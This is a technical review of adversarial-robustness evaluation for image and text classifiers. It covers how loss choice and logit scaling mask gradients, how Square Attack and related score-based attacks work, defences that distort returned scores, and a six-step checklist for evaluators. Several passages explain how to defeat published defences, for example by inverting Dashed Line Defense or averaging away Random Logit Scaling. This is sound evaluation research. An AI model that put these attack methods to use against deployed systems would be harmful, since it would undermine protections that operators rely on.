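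Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss improved the attack by half a point with small steps and by almost 17 points with steps of twice the perturbation budget. An evaluator who tried only small steps might therefore have concluded that the published figure was sound. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that very large steps work as a kind of informed random search. The loss still matters in that search because it determines the direction of each step.

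### Falls that the loss does not explain

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of Croce and Hein's 49 deterministic models, and by more than 30 points for eight of them. These drops are sometimes a poor measure of the effect of the loss, because APGD with cross-entropy was enough to lower the published accuracy by more than 10 points for six of the 13.

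| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted hidden space (Mustafa and colleagues) | 32.32% | 4.48% | 0.28% |
| JARN-AT1 (Chan and colleagues) | 15.5% | 1.90% | 0.26% |
| Diverse ensemble, first version | 34.0% | 3.53% | 1.02% |
| Diverse ensemble, second version | 30.4% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 52.4% | 32.38% | 18.50% |
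| Manifold mapping, MNIST (Taghanaki and colleagues) | 64.25% | 23.83% | 0.00% |

The model by Mustafa and colleagues correctly classified 17.04% of images under PGD with cross-entropy when the step size was a tenth of the perturbation budget, and 4.39% when it was twice the budget. An evaluator who changed the loss and the step size together could easily have attributed the effect of the step size to the loss.

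The k-winners-take-all model makes the gradient itself unreliable, because its output jumps as the input changes. Attacks using cross-entropy, the margin loss and both forms of DLR left accuracy between 31% and 33%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 20.44%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, it lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

The loss also mattered for the MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. APGD with cross-entropy left 23.83% of images correctly classified, while the margin loss and the DLR loss both lowered accuracy to zero. Croce and Hein had to retrain this model, so part of the drop from the published 64.25% may come from differences between their model and the original.

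Results for the randomised defences give another reason for caution. AutoAttack lowered the published figures for seven of the nine by more than 10 points, although cross-entropy was the stronger loss against all nine.

Croce and Hein argue for the DLR loss from its worst-case performance. For every model, they compared each attack in the ensemble with the best single attack. APGD with cross-entropy fell short of the best attack by up to 89 points, FAB by up to 59 and Square Attack by up to 70, while the gap for the targeted DLR attack was always less than 12 points.

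### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Harini Kannan and colleagues, 2018) proposed an earlier group of defences that acted directly on the logits. In the main version, the developer trains on attacked images and adds a penalty when the logits for an image differ from those for its attacked copy. The paper reported that accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%.

Two versions need less computation because they run no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly paired ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, calls the apparent success of clean pairing surprising, because the two images often belong to different classes. There is no obvious reason why giving images of a dog and a lorry similar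 logits should make either image harder to attack.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) soon overturned the main result in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They attacked the defence under the threat model its inventors had chosen, in which the attacker tries to make the model predict a particular wrong class. The model still classified only 0.6% of images correctly. They also plotted the loss around individual images and the paths their attacks took, and recommended such plots for testing other defences.

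Marius Mosbach and colleagues then tested all three versions in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), searching over PGD's settings and using many random restarts. They concluded that clean pairing and squeezing only make adversarial examples harder for a gradient attack to find. Adversarial pairing may add some real robustness, but much less than its inventors had reported.

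Logit pairing is weaker evidence about the loss than its name suggests. Logit squeezing makes the logits small, which causes a cross-entropy attack to push towards all the wrong classes at once, so a margin loss might have helped. But Mosbach and colleagues showed that the defences were weak by searching harder, which suggests that the loss surface also has many local peaks. If so, changing the loss may not be enough.

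### Geometry-aware reweighting

Multiplying the logits can also reveal that a defence is weak. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), a 2021 method, weights each training image by how many PGD steps it takes to make the model err. Images that need fewer steps are closer to the decision boundary and get more weight.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained with this method. They multiplied its logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy, but only when crafting the adversarial images. In the table, PGD-20 takes 20 steps from one random start, and PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five starts.

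| Training method | PGD-20, published | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+, published | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Hitaj and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 55% to 44%. In the published figures, GAIRAT is 7 points ahead of standard adversarial training under PGD-20. If each model is instead tested with the stronger of the two PGD-20 attacks, GAIRAT is almost 3 points behind. The published GAIRAT figure comes from the original paper, while Hitaj and colleagues attacked a copy they trained themselves, so small differences between the columns mean little. But they also tried scales from 0.01 to 100 and found that GAIRAT did worst at 10, while the other two models did worst at 1.

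They explain the fall by saying that larger logits restore a vanished gradient, and they cite Croce and Hein's experiment on the model of Atzmon and colleagues. But that experiment divided the logits. Multiplying logits by 10 shrinks the gradient further if it vanished because they were too large.

The opposite problem fits the results better. If GAIRAT's logits lie close together, an attack using cross-entropy tries to raise the logits of all the wrong classes, and multiplying the logits by 10 concentrates the attack on the runner-up. GAIRAT may keep the logits small by giving little weight to images far from the boundary, since training then does little to push their logits further apart. Hitaj and colleagues don't report the sizes of the logits, so this is a guess.

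Rounding probably explains why scaling weakened the attacks on the other two models. Multiplying by 10 pushes any margin above about 1.7 past the single-precision limit of 16.6.

Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 steps of PGD with a very small step size hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so adding steps did not reveal that its robustness was overestimated. They did not try the margin loss or the DLR loss, and they left AutoAttack for later work. A version of GAIRAT trained with additional images had kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the overestimate on the smaller training set may not apply to every model trained this way.

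### Miscalibrated text classifiers

Experiments on text classifiers show most clearly that temperature alone can hide adversarial examples. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided a trained classifier's logits by a very small or very large temperature. This doesn't change the predicted classes, so any improvement under attack had to be an illusion.

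Raina and colleagues' main example is DeBERTa, a language model, which they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. One of the attacks they used, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms and uses the model's probabilities to choose the replacements. It lowered the original classifier's accuracy from 88.96% to 20.42%. After they made the classifier overconfident, its accuracy under the same attack was 59.29%.

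They give two ways for an attacker to undo this. In the simpler one, the attacker uses a set of labelled reviews to find the temperature at which the model gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. This is a standard way to calibrate a classifier, which means making its confidence match how often it is right. The attacker then runs the attack on the recalibrated model and tests the resulting texts on the original one. The second way is to search directly for the temperature at which the attack succeeds most often on a validation set. This takes more computation because each temperature requires a new round of attacks.

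The table gives accuracy under PWWS. Gradient normalisation, used in some of the training methods, rescales the gradient during training.

| Classifier | Average confidence | No correction | Calibrated | Temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 20.42% | – | – |
| Made overconfident | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Made underconfident | 50.00007% | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
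| Ordinary training, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 53.03% | 21.36% | – |
| Danskin descent direction | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% | 22.16% |
| PGD training, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 64.45% | 25.20% | – |

The last three rows show that the problem can arise by accident. Danskin descent direction is a published form of adversarial training that had looked promising on images. Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to gradient normalisation, then added that step to other training methods and saw the same effect. Ordinary training with gradient normalisation uses no adversarial examples, yet it seemed to raise accuracy under attack from about 20% to 53%, until calibration removed nearly all of the gain.

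PGD training seems to help a little. Without gradient normalisation, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 26.70%, about 6 points higher than the original classifier's. With normalisation, the apparent gain was 44 points, but calibration reduced it to about 5.

Calibration failed on the underconfident model, where only the direct search restored the original accuracy. Raina and colleagues suggest that calibrating such a model is harder because the right temperature is in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

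Rounding is a likely cause of the illusion in this model. Single precision can store only about a dozen numbers between 50% and the average confidence of 50.00007%. Many word changes would therefore give exactly the same probability, and the attack could not identify which one helped most. With two classes and exact arithmetic, temperature can't change which of two edits lowers the correct class's probability more. But PWWS also uses how much the probability changes, so temperature could still affect its choices without rounding.

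Reusing adversarial texts made for an ordinary model is a less complete remedy. Raina and colleagues tested the classifier trained with Danskin descent direction on texts made for the original classifier. Its accuracy fell, but less than when they attacked it directly at a corrected temperature.

They also report one benefit of temperature that remained after calibration. Training with a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under PWWS from 21.36% to 31.49% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point. This resembles defensive distillation without the second network, which is a reason for some suspicion. The reported figures use the simple calibration, and the direct search might lower them. Still, the gain appeared with all four attacks they tried.

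### ConjMask

The widest recent gap between two losses is in Zhang, Lou and colleagues' *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026). They argue that a classifier cannot be both very accurate near its decision boundary and insensitive to small changes there. They treat strong alignment between an image's pixel values and its cross-entropy gradient as a warning sign, and designed a training method, ConjMask, to weaken that alignment.

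ConjMask starts with an ordinarily trained classifier. For each training image that the model misclassifies, or classifies correctly with confidence below 0.2, the developer multiplies every colour value by its slope. For ResNet-18, the developer then blends random noise into the 20% to 25% of values in each colour channel with the largest products. The developer trains the model on the resulting images with ordinary cross-entropy. The method uses no adversarial examples in training and does not alter images at test time.

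In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added LogitReg, which penalises the spread of an image's logits around their average and encourages the model to give similar probabilities for the masked image and an image of uniform brightness. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Every attack took 20 steps, and TRADES serves as a reference.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
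|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask and LogitReg | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
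| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49% | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask and LogitReg | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |

An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have ranked the ConjMask ResNet-18 more than 30 points above the TRADES model. With the DLR loss, the attack fooled the ConjMask model on nearly every image.

Zhang and colleagues say that ConjMask acts mainly on the link between the image and the cross-entropy gradient, so they expect its results to depend on the attacker's loss and do not present it as a complete defence. They think LogitReg covers a second weakness, in the logits, and restores robustness against the DLR loss. They recommend testing with several losses.

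The ResNet-18 with ConjMask alone is robust on at most 1.28% of the test images, although their account treats resistance to cross-entropy attacks as one kind of robustness among several. The budget is the same for every loss, and an adversarial image found with DLR counts against the model just as much as one found with cross-entropy. The 77% measures how badly cross-entropy guides the attack, which is gradient masking, even though the model uses no special trick at test time.

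Large logits would explain much of the pattern, because they would weaken cross-entropy but not the DLR loss. A penalty on the spread of the logits would then make cross-entropy effective again. When Zhang and colleagues added such a penalty, LogitReg, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy did fall, from 77.02% to 36.92%. Accuracy under DLR rose from 1.28% to 43.29%, which may reflect either real robustness or a weaker attack. The penalty also pushes the wrong classes' logits closer together, and when the second- and third-largest logits are nearly equal, the DLR loss barely changes with the correct class's logit. LogitReg is also similar to logit squeezing, which Mosbach and colleagues found to obstruct attacks without adding robustness.

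The gap between the two cross-entropy attacks is another reason for doubt. With the same loss and number of steps, the ResNet-18 with LogitReg kept 62.71% accuracy under PGD but only 36.92% under APGD. The difference for the TRADES model was 0.22 points. Because the choice of step sizes matters so much for the LogitReg model, a longer or better search may well lower its accuracy further.

Zhang and colleagues state that they did not test the models with the full AutoAttack. They omitted the targeted DLR attack and did not run the usual 100 iterations. They also ran a margin-loss attack and short versions of FAB and Square Attack, but left these out of their main results. The ResNet-18 with LogitReg looks comparable to TRADES under DLR, but its worst result is 36.92%, compared with 42.27% for TRADES.

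Zhang and colleagues report results for the two APGD attacks separately. The model still classified 36.92% of the test images correctly under the cross-entropy attack and 43.29% under the DLR attack. These figures add up to 80.21%, less than the 87.64% it classified correctly before any attack, so the two sets of images might not overlap at all. The combined accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under both attacks, could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 36.92%.

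## Does the loss matter when the attacker sees only the model's scores?

The loss still matters, because an attacker without gradients has to choose changes to the image by comparing loss values. On an ordinary ImageNet network, Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. On adversarially trained networks, the gap is only about 2 percentage points. Defenders can also exploit the attacker's reliance on loss values by distorting the scores a model returns without changing its answers.

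### Searching without gradients

A score-based attacker sends inputs to a model and reads the logits or probabilities. Some attacks use these to estimate the gradient, by shifting the image slightly in many random directions and measuring how the loss changes. In random search, which is simpler, the attacker proposes a random change and keeps it only if the new image's loss is better than the best so far.

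Random search uses only the order of the loss values, so two losses that rank every image in the same order produce the same attack. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant therefore doesn't change a search that uses the margin loss. With three or more classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss can rank images differently. Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1, 0), class 1 is correct, and a proposed change gives (5, 2.9, 2.5, 1). An attacker using cross-entropy keeps the change because the loss rises from 0.149 to 0.201, but an attacker using the margin loss rejects it because the margin widens from 2 to 2.1.

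An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin, because ln p_y − ln p_j equals z_y − z_j. This works as long as the model returns enough digits.

### Square Attack

Square Attack, the black-box member of AutoAttack, is a random search on the margin loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give these steps for an l-infinity budget:

1. Move every colour value up or down by the full budget, in random vertical stripes one pixel wide.
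2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the whole square to the original values plus the budget, or to the original values minus the budget.
3. Query the model and keep the new square if the margin has shrunk.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

With the ImageNet settings, the squares on an image 224 pixels wide shrink from 50 pixels across to 3 over 10,000 queries. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 (12.75/255), the attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on all the images, with a median of 11 queries. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the starting stripes were often enough.

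Square Attack can also get past gradient masking. On an MNIST model trained with clean logit pairing, one run of PGD left accuracy at 62.4%, PGD with up to 10,000 restarts lowered it to 4.1%, and one run of Square Attack lowered it to 6.1%. On a model trained with logit squeezing, the same three attacks left accuracy at 70.6%, 5.0% and 2.6%, respectively.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy on the target class. The target's logit has to exceed every other logit, and they suspect that the class with the highest other logit keeps changing, so later changes to the image cancel earlier ones. They noticed this mainly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but they give no figures comparing the two losses.

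### Cross-entropy against the margin loss

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran Square Attack with both losses on an ordinary ResNet-50, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries per image. They also tested a method that starts untargeted and soon fixes the leading wrong class as its target.

| Loss | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 2,601 |
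| Cross-entropy, target fixed early | 98.0% | 1,791 |
| Cross-entropy, target known from a trial run | 99.0% | 1,865 |
| Margin loss | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Margin loss, target fixed early | 98.7% | 1,583 |

The test used 100 images, but the margin-loss runs probably covered fewer, because 98.7% is not a possible share of 100 and would fit 74 successes out of 75. The smaller sample hardly matters for a gap of almost 14 points, but it means that 98.0% and 98.7% are effectively equal.

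Tariolle and Yger blame the failures of cross-entropy on "class drift", in which the probability taken from the correct class spreads over many wrong classes. Fixing a target turns cross-entropy into something close to the margin loss. The targeted loss is

−ln p_t = ln Σ exp(z_k − z_t)

where the sum runs over all classes. While the model is confident, the correct class's term dominates the sum, and the loss is roughly z_y − z_t. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and class 2 as the target, it is 2.15, compared with a margin of 2.

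A fixed target doesn't help the margin loss because the loss already compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class at every query. Fixing that class makes no difference while it scores highest, and only stops the attack from switching if another wrong class overtakes it. This experiment could hardly have shown a gain, since the margin loss failed on only about one image. The gains that Gowal and colleagues found from fixed targets came from trying several classes in turn, mostly on models that were much harder to break.

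Targeting a class helps only if that class is plausible. In runs with 10,000 queries, attacks using cross-entropy succeeded on 81% of images without a target and on 53% with a random target. Targeting the class with the second-highest score on the original image raised the success rate to 96%, and waiting five steps before choosing the target raised it to 99%.

On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, fixing a target made no significant difference to attacks using cross-entropy. Tariolle and Yger found that, against these models, attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 queries or failed, which left few cases where a better loss could help. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared the losses directly on two other adversarially trained models. The figures are accuracies after 2,500 queries of Square Attack.

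| Loss | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.17% | 52.84% |
| Margin loss | 69.67% | 51.12% |
| Probability margin | 69.38% | 50.59% |

The margin loss beats cross-entropy by 1.5 and 1.7 points, about the same as its average lead in white-box PGD attacks. The probability margin again does slightly better.

### Random Logit Scaling

A defender can disrupt attacks that rely on comparing loss values. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number for each query. This leaves the predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it distorts the model's confidence.

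Suppose the current image has a margin of 2 and a proposed change lowers it to 1.8. If the defence multiplies the first margin by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, the attacker sees margins of 1.0 and 2.7 and rejects a real improvement.

The damage lasts because the attacker keeps the best value seen so far. After a query with a very small factor, later queries can rarely beat its value. If the factors range from 0.5 to 1,000 and the true margin stays near 2, the attacker will accept only about nine of 10,000 proposals, and the random factors will determine which ones. A range of 0.5 to 10 does less harm because the smallest factor is about a tenth of the average instead of a thousandth.

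Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. With the wider range, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43.05% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 100% to 48.52% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Results varied more for attacks that estimate gradients. On the CIFAR-10 model, the success rate of Bandits fell from 100% to 1.56%, while NES still succeeded on 73.03% of images.

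In a further test, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased Square Attack's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.17%. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine robustness, but Square Attack fooled the same network on every image before they added the defence. The defence doesn't change any of the network's answers, so those adversarial examples still exist, and the small increase shows only that the attack had mostly stopped finding them.

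An attacker can reduce the randomness by sending each image several times and averaging the outputs. The table gives Square Attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. For comparison, the last column gives the rate against an older defence that adds random noise to the input.

| Queries averaged | Factors 0.5 to 10 | Factors 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% | 56.76% |
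| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% | 77.36% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% | 82.70% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% | 96.97% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% | 92.79% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% | 83.69% |

The last three rows come from a separate test on half as many images, so the jump between 10 and 25 may have other causes. Still, averaging clearly works, though it can take many queries. With the wider range, an attacker comparing margins of 2 and 1.8 needs about 100 queries for each image to pick the better one nine times out of ten. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with this one, lists Random Logit Scaling among the defences whose randomness attackers can average away. Its own defence alters the returned probabilities, within a limit and without relying on randomness, so that the slope of the probability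 margin misleads the attacker.

Dashtbani and colleagues also say that their defence does little against attacks that use only the predicted label. Such attacks usually need far more queries.

### What random scaling leaves visible

A random factor hides only one number per query, the common scale of the logits. If the factor is m, the attacker sees a margin of m(z_y − z_j). Its sign is the same as before, because m is positive, and this is why label-only attacks still work. Ratios of logit differences also survive:

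m(z₁ − z₂) / m(z₁ − z₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

Both differences come from the same query, so the factor cancels. The DLR loss is built on this ratio.

In the example, suppose the original logits are (5, 3, 1, 0) and the change produces (4.9, 3.1, 1, 0). If the defence scales these by 0.5 and 1.5, the attacker sees (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0) and (7.35, 4.65, 1.5, 0). The visible margin rises from 1.0 to 2.7, but the DLR ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.46, as it would without the defence. A Square Attack guided by the DLR loss would therefore accept and reject the same proposals whether or not the defence was running.

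Dashtbani and colleagues argue that their defence works against score-based attacks in general, because it corrupts the scores that every objective relies on. The algebra contradicts this for objectives built on ratios. They tested no such objective, and averaging was the only adapted attack they tried, so the weakness is predicted but has not been shown experimentally. The DLR loss might also guide a random search less well than the margin loss, since it can improve when only the third-highest logit falls.

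The prediction assumes that the model returns logits, as it does in their threat model. If it returned probabilities, the attacker could take logarithms and form the same ratios, but only for moderate factors. With a margin of 2 and a factor of 1,000, the runner-up's probability is e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which rounds to zero even in double precision.

### Defences that reshape the margin

Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed a defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), that distorts the margin by a fixed rule. It divides the possible margins into intervals, 6 units wide by default, and reverses the direction of changes within each. In the linear version, a true margin l between 0 and 6 becomes 6 − l, so an attack that lowers the margin from 2 to 1.8 appears to raise it from 4 to 4.2. The defence also adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy more closely.

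On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack left accuracy at 0.09% without AAA and 80.59% with it. Chen and colleagues state that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness and would undesirably raise accuracy under AutoAttack.

An attacker who notices the reversal can look for a higher margin instead. After 100 queries, this lowered accuracy under the linear version from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second version in which the reported margin follows a sine wave, rising and falling within each interval. Accuracy under this version stayed above 76% when the attack searched in the opposite direction or in both directions.

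Those tests stopped too early, at 100 queries. Two papers from 2026 describe nearly the same stronger attack, which lowers the reported margin until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. Dashtbani and colleagues call theirs the Pendulum attack. It raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 protected by the sine version, but successful runs took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

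In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found the same weakness on ImageNet and proposed a replacement. The table gives accuracy for one of their networks after up to 2,500 queries. The annealing attack sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a dead end.

| Search | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
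| Alternating direction | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

The annealing attack leaves accuracy at 61.5% even with no defence, so it is a weak attack on any model. The 66.3% that Fu and colleagues treat as their defence's worst case is therefore little evidence of what a better attack could do.

Their defence cuts each interval into narrow strips. The reported margin rises with the true one in every second strip and falls in the others. With the default settings, true margins of 2, 1.9 and 1.75 become 3.20, 1.23 and 3.03, so an attacker who has reached 1.9 will reject 1.75. But an attacker who knows the settings can recover the true margin from a single query, although Fu and colleagues say that the attacker cannot tell which kind of strip a value came from. By their formulas, the rising strips produce only values in the upper 70% of an interval,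 and the falling strips only values in the lower 30%. In the first interval, the true margin is (r − 1.8)/0.7 if the reported value r is above 1.8, and (1.8 − r)/0.3 if it is below. None of the four searches that Fu and colleagues tested uses this.

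## How can an evaluator tell whether a robustness figure depends on the loss?

An evaluator can attack the same images with several losses and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. If the losses give very different accuracies, the figure depends on the loss. Similar accuracies are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because several losses can fail on a model for the same reason. On one model trained with TRADES, cross-entropy and the DLR loss gave accuracies within half a point of each other, but the full AutoAttack brought accuracy more than eight points below either. The evaluator therefore also has to check the gradients, the search and the result of an attack that uses no gradients.

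### Six checks in working order

The checks start with the one that takes the least compute and end with the black-box attack, because that attack is a fair comparison only once the gradient attacks are as strong as the evaluator can make them.

| Check | Reason | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute gradients on a few images | An attack cannot move an image whose gradient is zero | A gradient that is exactly zero or changes from run to run | Gradients that are nonzero but misleading |
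| 2. Run cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR with the same settings | Each loss fails on different models | Gaps of more than a few points | A weakness that all three share |
| 3. Repeat cross-entropy with the logits multiplied by 0.01 to 100 | The scale changes the attack but not the model's answers | Lower accuracy at another scale | Scales that vary between images, or saturation inside the network |
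| 4. Fix the target class, trying several in turn | The runner-up may be out of reach | A large further fall | Classes left off the list |
| 5. Add steps and starting points, then widen the budget | A short attack may stop too early | Accuracy that keeps falling, or stays above zero with no budget limit | Dead ends that more steps do not escape |
| 6. Run a black-box attack | It has less information, so it should not win | It breaks images that the gradient attacks missed | Defences that distort the scores |

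In every run, the attack has to save each adversarial image as soon as it appears. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the run, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. On the k-winners-take-all defence, this mistake discarded successful attacks on 23% of the images.

### A vanished gradient, step by step

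SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for an open-source attack library, demonstrates the first two checks on a small scale. It attacks three test images on an MNIST classifier trained with defensive distillation. The l-infinity budget is 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and PGD takes 200 steps of 0.005 from the original image. These steps could cover a distance of 1.0, more than three times the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget. With cross-entropy as the loss, the model still classifies all three images correctly.

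The tutorial then considers two explanations, that the step size is too small or that the gradient is zero. Plots of the loss and the length of the gradient at every step show that the gradient is zero, because the softmax has saturated. When the tutorial replaces cross-entropy with the difference between logits and keeps every other setting the same, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

It also attacks the teacher, the network whose probabilities were used as labels to train the distilled network. The three images that fool the teacher also fool the distilled network. An evaluator could therefore have found the problem without changing the loss, by attacking a similar model and testing the resulting images on the distilled network.

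The evaluator should also look at the margins, because counting exact zeros misses some rounding failures. In single precision, cross-entropy already loses part of its gradient at margins above about 16.6.

### Comparing losses and scales

Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with two losses on defences whose published evaluations were already known to be wrong. They then corrected the attack for each defence by hand. Each figure is accuracy on 100 images.

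| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Attack fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector that rejects suspicious images | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected images | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | 51% | 70% | 1% |

DLR revealed the weakness of the distilled network, but cross-entropy was far stronger on the two defences that reject images. An evaluator who replaced cross-entropy with DLR would therefore have overestimated the robustness of those two. For the model with an extra class, Pintor and colleagues attribute DLR's failure to nearly equal scores, which make its divisor very small. Such scores can also hold the DLR loss near −1. Against random input transformations, both losses gave the same robustness figure, which was wrong by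 12 points.

For the scale check, the evaluator multiplies the logits by a factor only while making the adversarial images, then tests those images on the original model. The evaluator should try factors above and below 1, since dividing the logits exposed weaknesses in the model of Atzmon and colleagues and multiplying them exposed weaknesses in GAIRAT. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, supports including factors above 1 because it found that most of the l-infinity models it examined were underconfident. Their probabilities matched their accuracy better when the logits were enlarged by dividing them by a temperature below 1.

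The margin loss is a useful control because multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change the direction of its gradient. If cross-entropy matches the margin loss only after the evaluator rescales the logits, scale was probably the problem. If cross-entropy remains much weaker at every scale, the evaluator should look for another cause.

### When more steps are enough

To test whether an attack has converged, Pintor and colleagues record the best loss found so far at every step. They call the run incomplete if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. One published evaluation of an ensemble used ten steps of PGD, which left accuracy at 48%, but 100 steps reduced it to 0%.

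A flat curve can also mean that the attack never began to change the images. In the SecML-Torch demonstration, more steps at the same setting would not have changed the images, so the evaluator has to check the gradients before taking a flat curve as evidence of convergence.

Another test is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can always cause an error, so accuracy should fall to zero. Pintor and colleagues tried this on ten images for each of six models with published robustness claims. The attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too harsh. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well within 8/255, and running 17 attacks in sequence on nine leading CIFAR-10 models had lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points more than AutoAttack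 had. The test is better for finding broken attacks than for measuring the error in a robustness figure.

### What a black-box attack adds

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the k-winners-take-all model. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered that model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, so further attacks were warranted.

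If the black-box attack finds nothing, that is weaker evidence. The defence of Dashtbani and colleagues stops most of Square Attack's progress without removing any adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can also be weak against a randomised ensemble (a defence that combines several models at random) whose members mask their gradients. In that case, neither gradient attacks nor black-box attacks would reveal the weakness.

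### Overestimated robustness in TRADES training

A black-box attack was the most revealing check in the study by Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. TRADES minimises

cross-entropy(x, y) + β · max KL( p(x), p(x′) )

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the altered image x′ are from those for the original x. A larger β puts more weight on keeping them close. The attack used during training is therefore designed to change these probabilities and does not use the correct label.

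Li and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds. They selected a version of each network by its accuracy under ten steps of PGD, then ran AutoAttack on it. The table compares an ordinary run with one they call unstable.

| Attack | Ordinary run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
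| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

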